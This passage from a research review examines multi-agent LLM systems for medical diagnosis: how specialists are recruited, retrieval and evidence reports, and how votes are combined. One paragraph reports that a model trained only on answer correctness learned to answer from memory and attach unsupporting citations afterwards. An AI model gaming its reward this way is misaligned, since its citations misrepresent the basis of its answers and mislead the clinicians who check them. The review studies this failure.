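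*MedCollab* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a fixed pool of 23 hospital departments. A general practitioner agent scores each department's relevance to the case from 0 to 1, and the five highest-scoring departments join the team. Separate agents for pathology, laboratory medicine and radiology join if the record contains findings in their fields, and they turn the raw findings into structured reports. Each of the five specialists must then identify at least one condition in its own field that passages in the record support, or leave the team. This lets the system start with a wide selection and narrow it down, although each specialist judges whether its own field is relevant enough to stay.

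MedCollab reached 76.9% accuracy on ClinicalBench, a set of 1,500 cases in English and Chinese, while its base model GPT-4o scored 65.5% alone. Recruitment alone can't explain this lead, because two reduced versions of MedCollab still recruited specialists and did much worse than GPT-4o alone. Accuracy fell to 49.7% when Zhan and colleagues removed the step that audits the specialists' arguments, and to 52.9% when they instead removed the step that links diseases into chains.

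### Learning which specialist to call next

*MedRoute* uses a trained router, rather than the main model's judgment, to choose which specialists to call. To build the pool of specialists, the developers asked GPT-4.1-mini to suggest three to seven for each question in their data and kept the most frequent suggestions. The router is a small neural network that takes in the question, the pool and the diagnoses so far, and outputs a probability for each specialist. It chooses again after every consultation until the general practitioner agent decides that no more specialists are needed. A moderator then writes the final answer. Because the team isn't fixed at the start, the router could call a vascular surgeon if a lung specialist reported that the chest pain didn't fit an embolism well.

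The correct order of specialists for a question is unknown, so the router learns from whether the final answer is correct. The reward is 0 for a wrong answer and 0.98 to the power l for a correct answer after l specialists. That is 0.94 for three specialists and 0.89 for six, which gives the router a slight incentive to keep consultations short. For each training question, the software tries up to eight routes and stops at the first correct answer. It then compares each route's reward with the average for that question and makes the choices on above-average routes more probable.

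The router learns only from questions where some routes fail before one succeeds. If the first route succeeds, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and provides no training signal. Even when the router does learn, the successful route may have been lucky rather than better, because the agents' answers vary at random between attempts. The reward also does not depend on whether a specialist makes clinical sense, so a role that happens to make the base model answer more carefully would receive the same reward as the medically appropriate one.

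With GPT-4.1-mini as the base model, MedRoute scored 88.8% on MedQA, against 85.9% for the same model alone. The lead was 4.1 points on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, and between 0.1 and 0.7 points on three sets of medical images. The main comparisons don't include a team with randomly chosen specialists, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain came from the router. With a weaker base model, Medichat-Llama3-8B, MedRoute scored lower on MedQA than the model alone, 42.0% against 45.7%.

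### Plausible teams and correct diagnoses

Lu and colleagues checked whether CAMP's choices of specialist make clinical sense by comparing them with the hospital service that treated each patient. The main model was not given this information. For psychiatric patients, 70% of the chosen specialists were psychiatrists. The share of specialists who matched the service was 50% in obstetrics and gynaecology, and between 35% and 41% in neurosurgery, neurology and orthopaedics. Many of the other choices were also reasonable. For example, a third of the specialists chosen for podiatry patients were endocrinologists, presumably because diabetes often damages the feet.

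These percentages are shares of specialists, not patients. Every CAMP panel has three members, so one neurologist on each neurology patient's panel would give a share of 33%. A share of 35% to 41% is therefore about as high as it needs to be. The 70% in psychiatry means that, on average, about two of the three members were psychiatrists, which leaves little room for an agent that might suspect a bodily cause, such as thyroid disease, behind a psychiatric symptom.

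Agreement with the hospital service is a sign that the main model understood what kind of case it had. Lu and colleagues say that it doesn't establish a link to prediction quality. They could have tested for that link by giving some panels the wrong specialists and measuring how far accuracy fell.

MedCollab's results allow a rough check of the same question. On ClinicalBench, the system named the right department in 94.3% of cases, the right main diagnosis in 76.9%, and both in 72.4%. The diagnosis was therefore right in about 77% of the cases where the department was right (72.4/94.3) and about 79% of those where it was wrong (4.5/5.7). On 983 cases from MIMIC-IV, both figures are about 58%. These results do not support the idea that a well-chosen specialty leads to a correct diagnosis. The check is only rough because up to five departments take part, so the right one may have been present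 even when the system named another.

The size of the team matters less than one might expect. Lu and colleagues varied the number of specialists in CAMP on 200 cases with Llama-3.1-70B:

| Specialists | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 64.8 | 67.8 | 69.0 | 67.4 | 68.2 | 67.2 | 68.2 |

Adding specialists beyond three brought no further gains. Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra specialists mostly repeat what the panel has already covered, as we would expect from copies of one model. The differences among panels of two to seven are too small to interpret on 200 cases, so the test gives no strong reason to prefer three specialists to two. CAMP also scored higher in the main experiment, at 87.5, with the same base model and three specialists, and this gap is unexplained. Either the 200 cases were much harder or Lu and colleagues calculated the score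 differently.

EMRC uses a different model for each specialist. Its accuracy on the MMLU-Pro health questions rose from 70.8% with one model to 74.5% with four, then fell to 73.1% with five. EMRC adds models in order of rank, starting with the highest, so a larger team brings in more knowledge but also weaker answers.

### Recruiting during the discussion

All the rules so far rely on a main model, a table or a router to pick the specialists. KAMAC, a system from 2025, instead adds specialists when the agents already at work report that relevant knowledge is missing. Riccio, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) tested this approach in *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning*. After confirming that their copy of KAMAC reproduced the published MedQA result to within one question, they ran it on 894 hard questions. With GPT-4.1-mini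 as the base model, the agents asked for help on only 3 questions, although they got 75.3% (about 670) wrong. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, they asked for help on 219 questions and got 82.7% wrong.

In another experiment, Riccio and colleagues started with two specialists, asked them after every turn whether the panel lacked a specialty, and recruited another specialist if any of them said yes. With this procedure, GPT-4.1-mini recruited on 34 of 100 MedQA questions. Although the two experiments used different questions, the increase from 0.3% to 34% suggests that the number of requests depends heavily on how and how often the system asks. The 0.3% rate is therefore not enough to conclude that the model cannot identify gaps in its knowledge.

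Riccio and colleagues propose putting a critic outside the panel. After each turn, the critic checks the discussion for a serious weakness, such as a diagnosis that nobody considered or a claim without evidence. It describes the gap but doesn't fill it. The panel members then judge whether filling it takes a specialty they lack. If at least one judges that it does, a recruiter adds up to two specialists, who receive the discussion so far. The panel can grow to five members, and the final answer is the one with the most votes.

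Riccio and colleagues ran the panel with and without the critic, and with and without recruitment, to separate their effects. They used the 862 questions in MedAgentsBench.

| Base model and questions | Fixed panel | Self-triggered recruitment | Critic only | Critic and recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 862 questions | 18.1% | 16.9% | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| The same, mean of three runs | 17.6% | 17.4% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
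| Grok 4.1 Fast, 862 questions | 24.1% | 23.9% | 27.0% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 MedQA questions | 44% | 43% | 46% | 54% |

Recruitment that the agents triggered themselves did not help with any of the three models. It doesn't seem to do real harm either, since the loss of 1.2 points in the first row shrank to 0.2 when Riccio and colleagues repeated the experiment. The critic alone helped every time, by two to three points.

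The effect of adding recruitment to the critic varies much more. It raised accuracy by 0.8 points, or seven questions out of 862, in the single run with GPT-4o-mini, and by 5.7 points with Grok. The eight-point gain with GPT-4.1-mini was measured on only 100 questions, but the same model also gained two to seven points on each of three other sets of 100. Over all 400 questions, recruitment raised the number of correct answers from 140 to 161, which is unlikely to be chance. On MedQA, recruitment lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by an average of three points over three runs but raised Grok's by fifteen. A hospital that tested the method with one base model would learn little about how it performs with another.

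It is also unclear why recruitment helps when it does. Riccio and colleagues describe a question about a young man with very high blood sugar and too much acid in his blood. An emergency physician and an endocrinologist disagreed about whether to continue insulin. After the critic pointed out that his blood was still too acidic, the system recruited a clinical pharmacologist, who argued for continuing insulin, and the panel settled on the correct answer. Endocrinologists routinely manage insulin, so the pharmacologist added little missing expertise, and any third agent would have broken the tie. The new agent may have helped because of its role, because the critic had given it a precise problem to solve, or only because it added a third vote.

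A control with equal computation would narrow down the explanation, but Riccio and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run one. Their adaptive versions make roughly three to five additional model calls per turn, and a discussion can last nine turns. They reply that not all extra calls help, because self-triggered recruitment also uses them and achieves nothing. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the critic needs specialists, because self-triggered recruitment also lacks the critic's description of the gap. A useful control would keep the critic and add a general physician whenever the full system adds a specialist. If the general physician helped as much, the benefit would not come from the specialty. One comparison in the same work already suggests this. A single GPT-4o-mini agent with no specialty and no retrieval answered 23.4% of the 862 questions correctly, more than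 any of the four panels using that model.

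## What an evidence report adds

After assessing the man with chest pain, a specialist agent could send the main model only an answer, such as "aortic dissection", or add a confidence score, such as 0.25. Neither gives the main model anything to check. A chain of reasoning, in which a model works towards its answer step by step, provides more information, but it doesn't have to show where each claim comes from.

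An evidence report links its findings for or against a diagnosis to sources outside the agent, either facts in the patient's record or passages in medical texts. For example, if a report cites a passage for the claim that high blood pressure makes a dissection more likely, the main model or a doctor can read that passage.

The reports in ConfAgents fall a little short of this, because the published prompts don't ask for citations. A paragraph may mix claims from the medical manual with claims from the specialist's memory, and the main model can't reliably tell them apart.

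### The search loop in ConfAgents

Each specialist in ConfAgents works alone and repeats four steps:

1. It splits its task into three search questions.
2. For each question, the software returns the three closest passages from the Merck Manual, a general medical reference work.
3. The specialist writes a report from the case and the passages.
4. It judges the case in the light of the report. If the judgement is clear, the loop ends. Otherwise the specialist refines its questions and starts again, for up to three rounds.

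A specialist therefore reads at most 27 passages. The published prompt for the last step asks only for reasoning and one answer letter, so it is uncertain how the software recognises an unclear judgement.

One round for the man with chest pain might look like this, with a vascular surgeon agent investigating dissection:

| Search question | What a medical manual would offer | What the man's record contains |
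|---|---|---|
| Which symptoms and risk factors suggest a dissection? | Sudden severe pain, long-standing high blood pressure | Both |
| Which signs separate a dissection from an embolism? | Different blood pressure in the two arms | No comparison of the arms |
| Which test confirms a dissection? | A CT scan with contrast dye | No scan |

A good report would state that the man's symptoms fit a dissection, that his long flight fits an embolism better, and that the findings needed to decide between them are missing. More rounds won't supply those findings, because the loop only searches the manual and can't examine the patient. The most useful advice would be to measure the blood pressure in both arms and order the scan, but the prompt requires the letter of an answer choice. Exam questions rarely expose this problem, since they usually contain the facts needed to answer them.

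### Where the ten points came from

Zhao and colleagues tested the loop by limiting it to one round of retrieval, using the same questions and base model as in their test of the gate.

| Version | Accuracy | Time per question | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 65.7% | 7 s | not given |
| One round of retrieval | 65.5% | 11 s | 11,093 |
| Full loop, up to three rounds | 75.7% | 66 s | 97,268 |

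At face value, recruiting specialists and searching once brings no improvement, and the whole gain comes from searching again. The ten-point difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

The amount of text makes this explanation doubtful. If the rounds are of similar length, cutting three to one should leave at least a third of the specialists' output. The one-round version generated only about a ninth of the text and took just four seconds longer than the main model alone. It probably left out more than the repeated rounds or called the team less often, so repetition probably doesn't account for all ten points.

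Even a clean comparison would not separate the effect of new passages from that of extra attempts at the question. The missing control is a single agent without a specialty that runs the same loop over the same manual. If that agent also reached about 75%, the gain could not be attributed to using a team.

Riccio and colleagues came close to running this control on their own system. Using GPT-4o-mini on the 862 hard questions of MedAgentsBench, a single general agent with a critic and targeted retrieval scored 26.3%. A panel of two specialists with the same kind of help also scored 26.3%, though its discussion took many more model calls.

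### Searching before or after a first answer

The single agent's 26.3% comes from an experiment on when to search. In the versions that searched a fixed collection of research abstracts and medical textbooks, the software retrieved 16 passages per query, and a separate component condensed them into a brief of five to eight points. Riccio and colleagues also ran a smaller test of live web search on 100 MedQA questions, using a different set-up.

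| When the system searched | Basis of the query | Fixed collection | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | none | 23.4% | 36% |
| At the start | the question | 23.7% | 41% |
| After a first answer | the agent's reasoning | 24.4% | not tested |
| After a critic named a gap | the gap | 26.3% | 47% |

On the fixed collection, the first three results differ by at most nine questions, so their order means little. The last is 25 questions better than no retrieval. Retrieval also improved accuracy with other base models and set-ups. When Riccio and colleagues added targeted retrieval to a specialist panel that already had a critic, accuracy rose from 20.3% to 26.3% with GPT-4o-mini and from 27.0% to 35.2% with Grok.

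Searching at the start had a small effect on average, but the effect varied widely between question sets. The search raised accuracy by eight points on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions, and lowered it by six on PubMedQA, so early passages can evidently mislead as well as help.

The ConfAgents prompt for generating search questions doesn't include any gap in an agent's reasoning. The first round therefore resembles a search done at the start, which may help explain why one round added nothing. Later rounds at least come after a first judgement.

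### Accurate passages about the wrong nerve

One of the 862 questions describes a man who loses feeling along the outer side of his forearm after heavy lifting. His thumb feels normal, and doctors have ruled out a problem in his neck. The question is which movement will be weak. The answer is bending the elbow, because the musculocutaneous nerve serves both that patch of skin and the muscles that bend the elbow.

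Both versions of the system initially considered the radial nerve, which controls the muscles that extend the wrist. The version that searched first retrieved passages that correctly explained how radial nerve damage weakens the wrist. Its critic later mentioned the right nerve, but the final answer was still wrist extension. In the version where the agents reasoned first, the critic questioned the radial nerve before the system retrieved any passages. The system then searched for information on the nerves of the outer forearm and changed its answer to the elbow.

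The passages about the radial nerve were true, so a fact-checker would have approved them, but they were irrelevant and made the wrong answer look well supported. For the man with chest pain, a search that starts from his flight could likewise return accurate passages about clots after long journeys. Riccio and colleagues chose the nerve case as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how often this happens.

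Another case shows that a narrow query can help by targeting the difference between two candidate diagnoses, even when the critic has missed the relevant gap. Two specialists disagreed on whether a woman had fibroids or adenomyosis, in which the lining of the uterus grows into its muscle. The critic warned about cancer, which didn't help to choose between the two. The component that writes the queries wrote one about which examination findings distinguish adenomyosis from fibroids. The answer was that adenomyosis usually makes the uterus round, while fibroids make it irregular, and this settled the disagreement.

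### When more specialists make good evidence worse

Recruiting specialists on top of targeted retrieval lowered accuracy, even though each method can improve a panel by itself. Accuracy fell from 26.3% to 23.0% with GPT-4o-mini and from 36.0% to 33.9% with GPT-4.1-mini.

Riccio and colleagues suggest that the brief and the new specialist address the same gap, and that the final vote therefore counts the same evidence more than once. To test a remedy, they withheld the brief from recruited specialists and had them advise the moderator instead of joining the discussion. GPT-4.1-mini rose to 37.0%, slightly above its score with retrieval alone. GPT-4o-mini recovered only to 23.9%, and Grok did slightly worse than when the specialists shared the brief.

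If double counting were the main cause, the change should have recovered most of the loss with every model. It also altered two things at once, so even GPT-4.1-mini's improvement may not have come from withholding the brief. The cause is still unknown, but a designer can't assume that adding another specialist is harmless once a panel has good evidence.

### One manual and an assigned hypothesis

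All specialists in ConfAgents search the same manual. If the lung specialist and the vascular surgeon both rely on one outdated page, their two reports amount to one piece of evidence. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that errors and gaps in the manual can affect the final diagnosis.

Agents can be more independent if they start from different facts. *Tree-of-Reasoning* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives the patient's history, laboratory results, imaging findings and pathology findings each to a separate agent. A mistake in reading the imaging report then doesn't automatically affect the agent that reads the laboratory results, at least until the agents begin to discuss the case.

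Another weakness comes from giving a specialist a hypothesis to investigate, as ConfAgents does in its formal description. An agent that searches for signs of dissection will mostly find text about dissection, and may then argue for it. In one of Peng and colleagues' published examples, an agent that suspected tuberculosis included a negative tuberculosis test among its three pieces of evidence, commenting that false negatives are possible. The format had a place for evidence under each diagnosis but no separate place for evidence against it.

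A finding favours dissection over embolism only if it is more common in dissection. The likelihood ratio expresses this exactly:

likelihood ratio = P(finding | dissection) / P(finding | embolism)

Multiplying the odds before the finding by this ratio gives the odds after it. The main model gave dissection 0.25 and embolism 0.55, so the odds of dissection against embolism are 0.45. Suppose, with invented figures, that sudden chest pain occurs in 80% of dissections and 70% of embolisms. The ratio is about 1.1, and the odds rise only to 0.52. If a blood pressure difference between the arms occurs in 30% of dissections and 5% of embolisms, the ratio is 6, and the odds rise from 0.45 to 2.7.

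The man's chest pain is consistent with both dissection and embolism, so a report that makes the case for only one of them could accurately list the pain as support, but this would barely help the main model determine which disease he has. Reports are more useful when every specialist compares the same findings across all the candidate diseases.

### Claims that their sources do not support

A report can also cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) separates the questions of whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it applies to the user's situation. The passages about the radial nerve existed and supported the claims the system drew from them, but they didn't apply to the patient.

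Checking that sources exist catches few problems. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests AI agents on unsolved biomedical research questions, almost every citation was real, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim. The language model that judged them read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed some support in the full papers. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources failed to support about 30% of the statements.

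Much of the trouble starts with the retrieved passages. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts examined each stage of retrieval for 200 questions. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, falling to 15% for exam-style questions. GPT-4o used about half of the relevant passages, and most of the passages it cited were irrelevant. Its answers were up to 6% less factual with retrieval than without.

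These results come from a standard method that gives the model 16 unfiltered passages. When Kim, Sohn and colleagues filtered out irrelevant passages and rewrote the queries, GPT-4o improved by 6.6% on a hard exam set. The source also matters. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026) restricted the search to the clinical guideline that its questions came from, and the rate of unsupported or false content fell from 42% to 4%, according to an automated judge. In a general emergency case, however, the right guideline isn't known in advance.

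A model can give a correct answer without good evidence to support it. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge the risk of bias in 97 clinical trials. On a two-way scale, 90% to 98% of the judgements matched those of human reviewers, but the trial reports supported only 60% to 65% of the models' outputs. Some of this gap may come from the checking method, which looked at only five passages per claim and could have missed the one that supported it.

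Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its citations less reliable. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a small medical model this way. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims that had no citation, or cited a passage that didn't support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model had learned to answer from memory and attach sources afterwards. In another version, a correct answer earned credit only if every claim cited a passage that a checking model accepted as support. The share of uncited or unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%. A different language model graded the claims for the evaluation, but it may miss the same errors as the checking model used in training, so the true share could be higher than 4.7%.

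A team that doesn't train its own model can add a check after the report. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a system that splits an answer into single claims and compares each with the source text. How to fix a failed claim depends on why it failed. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), reviewers recorded whether the system had misused a document it had found, missed a document in the record, or needed information that the record didn't contain. For the man with chest pain, better searching could find a missed document, but only a doctor can supply the missing scan.

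### Changing the evidence to test it

A system can test which findings matter by changing them and seeing whether the diagnosis changes, rather than by asking an agent. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system based on a question from medical training: what would you think if this symptom were absent?

1. A specialist agent picks out the findings that support a candidate diagnosis.
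2. It rewrites the case with those findings removed, reversed, replaced, or made milder or more severe. Occasionally it inserts a new finding.
3. It diagnoses the edited case, and the software calculates the counterfactual probability gap, |P(d | original case) − P(d′ | edited case)|. Here d is the original diagnosis and d′ is the diagnosis the agent prefers after the edit.
4. The most informative edits go into the specialists' discussion.

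The formula can hide a large effect because d and d′ may be different diseases. If deleting the long flight lowers embolism from 0.55 to 0.20 and raises dissection to 0.50, the gap is only |0.55 − 0.50| = 0.05, although the diagnosis has changed from embolism to dissection. Comparing the probability of embolism before and after the edit would give 0.35. The software separately scores how much the diagnosis changed, so the edit can still reach the discussion, but a specialist that looks only at the gap would treat the flight as unimportant.

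Even a better formula would measure only how much the model relies on a finding, not whether it should. If the main model gives long flights too much weight, deleting the flight will produce a large gap and make the flight look like strong evidence. The method still helps a doctor see that the diagnosis depends on the flight.

When You et al. removed the editing step, accuracy fell from 43.3% to 23.3%, or from 13 correct diagnoses to 7. The test had only 30 cases, so the true effect could be much smaller. Two physicians also compared 12 pairs of explanations. They trusted the new system's explanation more in two thirds of their judgements and a single model's more in one sixth, but still found factual errors in 37.5% of the new system's explanations.

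Peng and colleagues make the evidence easier to inspect by arranging it as a tree. Each diagnosis branches into the reasoning behind it, and the reasoning branches into findings from the patient's record. The agents then review one another's trees. On records from 952 hospital patients, replacing the trees with ordinary text lowered the F1 score from 62.7 to 51.1. Removing the mutual review lowered the score by 5.5 points, and removing retrieval from medical texts lowered it by 2.7.

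For these patients, keeping track of the record seems to have mattered more than looking up medical knowledge. Many had several diseases, and the task was to pick all of them from a list, so a system could lose many points by overlooking a finding. Some records also made the diagnosis almost obvious, as in a published case where the pathology report already named an invasive breast cancer. The man with chest pain has a short record and no scan, so a tree would probably help less with his diagnosis.

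## Counting the specialists' votes

Once the specialists have responded, the system must combine their opinions into one diagnosis. The simplest method is a tally, in which software applies a fixed rule to the specialists' answers without using the reports that support them.

### Four rules and one ballot

Suppose that a cardiologist joins the lung specialist and the vascular surgeon on the case of the man with chest pain. Each agent ranks the four diagnoses and states its confidence in its first choice. With invented numbers, the ballot might look like this:

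| Agent | Ranking | Confidence | Role weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vascular surgeon | dissection, heart attack, pericarditis, embolism | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Lung specialist | embolism, dissection, heart attack, pericarditis | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Cardiologist | embolism, dissection, heart attack, pericarditis | 0.40 | 0.2 |

Four common rules disagree about who wins:

| Rule | What it adds up | Embolism | Dissection | Winner |
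|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | one vote per agent | 2 | 1 | embolism |
| Confidence-weighted vote | each agent's confidence in its first choice | 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85 | 0.90 | dissection |
| Borda count | 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third, 0 for last | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | dissection |
| Role-weighted vote | a fixed weight per specialty | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |

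The confidence-weighted result depends on the surgeon's confidence of 0.90, which may be far too high. Dissection wins the Borda count because the surgeon ranked heart attack and pericarditis, which no agent put first, above embolism. If the agents ranked only embolism and dissection, embolism would win by two points to one.

*TeamMedAgents* (Mishra, Arvan and Zalake, 2026) assigns role weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a team of three agents, in order of their relevance to the case. In a plain weighted vote, the other two agents could tie with the first but never outvote it. The system also multiplies the team leader's weight by 1.5, so a leader with the top weight would always win such a vote. However, the system applies the weights to a Borda count and adds a trust score for each agent. Trust starts at 0.8 and depends partly on agreement with the emerging consensus, so an agent can lose influence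 simply by dissenting.

*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable criteria. One criterion is that a losing option should not affect the order of the others, which the Borda count violates, as shown above. But Arrow's theorem is about preferences, whereas a patient has a true diagnosis, so a designer can compare rules by how often they are right.

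### Condorcet's argument

The case for counting votes rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It has three premises:

1. Each voter is right more often than not.
2. The voters err independently of one another.
3. They all judge the same question, which has two possible answers.

As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the result for equally accurate voters, the probability that the majority is right then rises with every step to a larger odd number of voters, and approaches 1. With three agents that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

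0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

Eleven such agents would reach 92%.

The first premise is least likely to hold for the cases that a gate sends to the team. If the man has a dissection and each of three independent agents names it with a probability of 0.25, as the main model did, at least two of them will name it 15.6% of the time, so a majority vote would miss it more often than a single agent would.

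Some teams also break the third premise. If one specialist investigates whether the man has an embolism and another whether he has a dissection, two answers of "yes" support different diagnoses. In MedAgents, the experts vote on whether a report fits their own opinions rather than on a diagnosis.

The gain from voting depends mostly on the second premise, that the agents err independently. Suppose that in 60% of cases the three agents are all right or all wrong together, and that they err independently in the rest. The majority is then right in 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 78.4% = 73.4% of cases, a gain of 3.4 percentage points over a single agent instead of 8.4. With the same 60% overlap, even an unlimited number of agents could reach only 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 100% = 82%.

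*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) expresses the loss as an effective number of voters, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of agents and ρ is the average pairwise correlation of their correctness. In the example ρ is 0.6, so three agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more agents cannot raise that number above 1.7.

### Copies of one model make the same mistakes

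Agents that run on the same base model share its gaps in knowledge, so it is harder to assume that their votes are independent. Their answers can differ only because of their role prompts, the passages they retrieve and randomness in text generation.

A test from outside medicine shows that such differences may achieve little. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), one model labelled speakers in recordings of council meetings in three ways, each with different examples or context. The three versions were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, one point above the best version. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94% of the time.

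In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers per MedQA question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them. If each answer independently had a 30% chance of being wrong, all eight would be wrong on fewer than one question in 10,000. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous votes were wrong.

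The agents in TeamMedAgents were nearly unanimous too. Before any discussion, they disagreed on only 1.7% of text questions. With the small model Gemma-3-4B, the team nevertheless got about half of these questions wrong. The choice between majority, Borda and weighted voting can hardly matter when the ballots are almost always identical. (Mishra and colleagues give the same 1.7% for GPT-4o, so it may be a pooled figure.)

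### Different models make similar mistakes

Using several base models helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one collection and 42% in the other, compared with the 33% and 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even after the analysis allowed for shared companies and architectures, which is a drawback of building a team from the best models available.

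Part of this agreement arises because any model is prone to choosing certain wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by measuring how often other models chose the same wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the average pair still failed together more than expected, by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. In a vote, a shared wrong answer gains votes whatever the cause of the agreement.

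*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on judging how two sentences relate in meaning. The panel was worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and its accuracy was 8 to 22 points lower than predicted for independent votes. Weighting the votes can't solve this, because it changes how much each answer counts without adding information.

The same pattern appears on medical exams. Nananukul and Kejriwal took a majority vote among twelve models on 3,076 questions and got 88.0% right, while the best single model got 88.3% at about a tenth of the price. All twelve models were wrong on 107 questions. If their errors were independent, there would be practically no such questions, though faulty answer keys may explain a few. Even the best possible committee, which Nananukul and Kejriwal picked after seeing the results, reached only 89.4%.

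The gap can be larger in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote cannot identify which one.

These comparisons are demanding because they measure the vote against the panel's best member, which is known only after testing. A vote may still beat a typical member. The votes were also at a disadvantage because both panels mixed strong models with much weaker ones, and the weaker models can outvote the strong ones.

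### Voting compared with debate

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting alone with voting after discussion, which might make better use of several agents when their votes are so correlated. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven test sets, and the software took the most common answer. In the debate versions, the copies read one another's answers and revised their own over two to five rounds before the vote.

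| Base model | One agent | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the gain that earlier work credited to debate. The averages support this, but for Qwen, voting's lead over debate comes entirely from one set of arithmetic problems, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%.

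Only one of the seven sets is medical, and neither voting nor debate was clearly better on it. Voting did worse than every form of debate with Qwen models but better than every form with Llama models. When the Qwen agents had different roles, including a doctor and a psychologist, the best form of debate scored 84.2% and voting scored 82.4%, a difference of about five questions.

Choi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Their model represents an agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The urn might hold seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random. Whenever it receives another agent's answer, it adds one ball of that answer's colour.

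If the colleague has the same urn, it gives the right answer with a probability of 0.7. The agent's share of right balls then becomes 8/11 with a probability of 0.7, or 7/11 with a probability of 0.3. The expected share is 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7, the same as before. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. Debate moves individual agents towards or away from the truth, but it doesn't improve their accuracy on average. In the experiments, the agents' mean accuracy barely changed from round to round.

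A vote, by contrast, magnifies a small lead. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough group of independent agents will almost certainly pick the right answer if it is the most likely one, even when its probability is below one half. With four possible answers and a lead of 0.3 over the runner-up, their general bound applies only to groups of more than 44 agents, but they also provide a sharper analysis for small groups.

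Agents in the urn model count their colleagues' answers but ignore the reasons, which evidence reports are meant to provide. A surgeon who points to a difference in blood pressure between the two arms adds one ball, the same as a surgeon who guesses. The theorem therefore applies to discussions in which nobody contributes new information, and it doesn't rule out a benefit from reports that do.

### The voting baselines in MDAgents

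Kim and colleagues compared MDAgents with several voting teams, all running on GPT-4. On MedQA, majority voting scored 80.6%, weighted voting 78.8% and the Borda count 70.3%. A single GPT-4 agent that they sampled repeatedly scored 83.9%.

Both methods use voting. One takes a vote across the team, and the other takes the most common answer from repeated samples of a single agent, so the single agent's lead does not necessarily count against voting. The single agent was also given worked examples, which may have helped. With 50 questions per dataset, its lead of 3.3 points amounts to fewer than two questions.

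Across the ten datasets, the team's majority vote beat the repeatedly sampled agent on five and lost on five, averaging 64.7% to the agent's 63.5%. The Borda count averaged 59.9%. One plausible reason for its lower score is that it awards points for how the wrong answers are ranked, and a model may identify the right answer but have no good basis for ranking the others.

### Teams from three companies

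*Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models from different companies make a better team. Three doctor agents took turns proposing and revising a ranked list of diagnoses, then a supervisor closed the discussion and wrote the final list. The doctors had no specialties, so teams differed only in their base models. The teams diagnosed 498 patients with rare diseases from the RareBench collection and 165 difficult published cases from DiagnosisArena.

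| Doctors | RareBench, right diagnosis first | RareBench, right diagnosis in top ten | DiagnosisArena, right diagnosis first |
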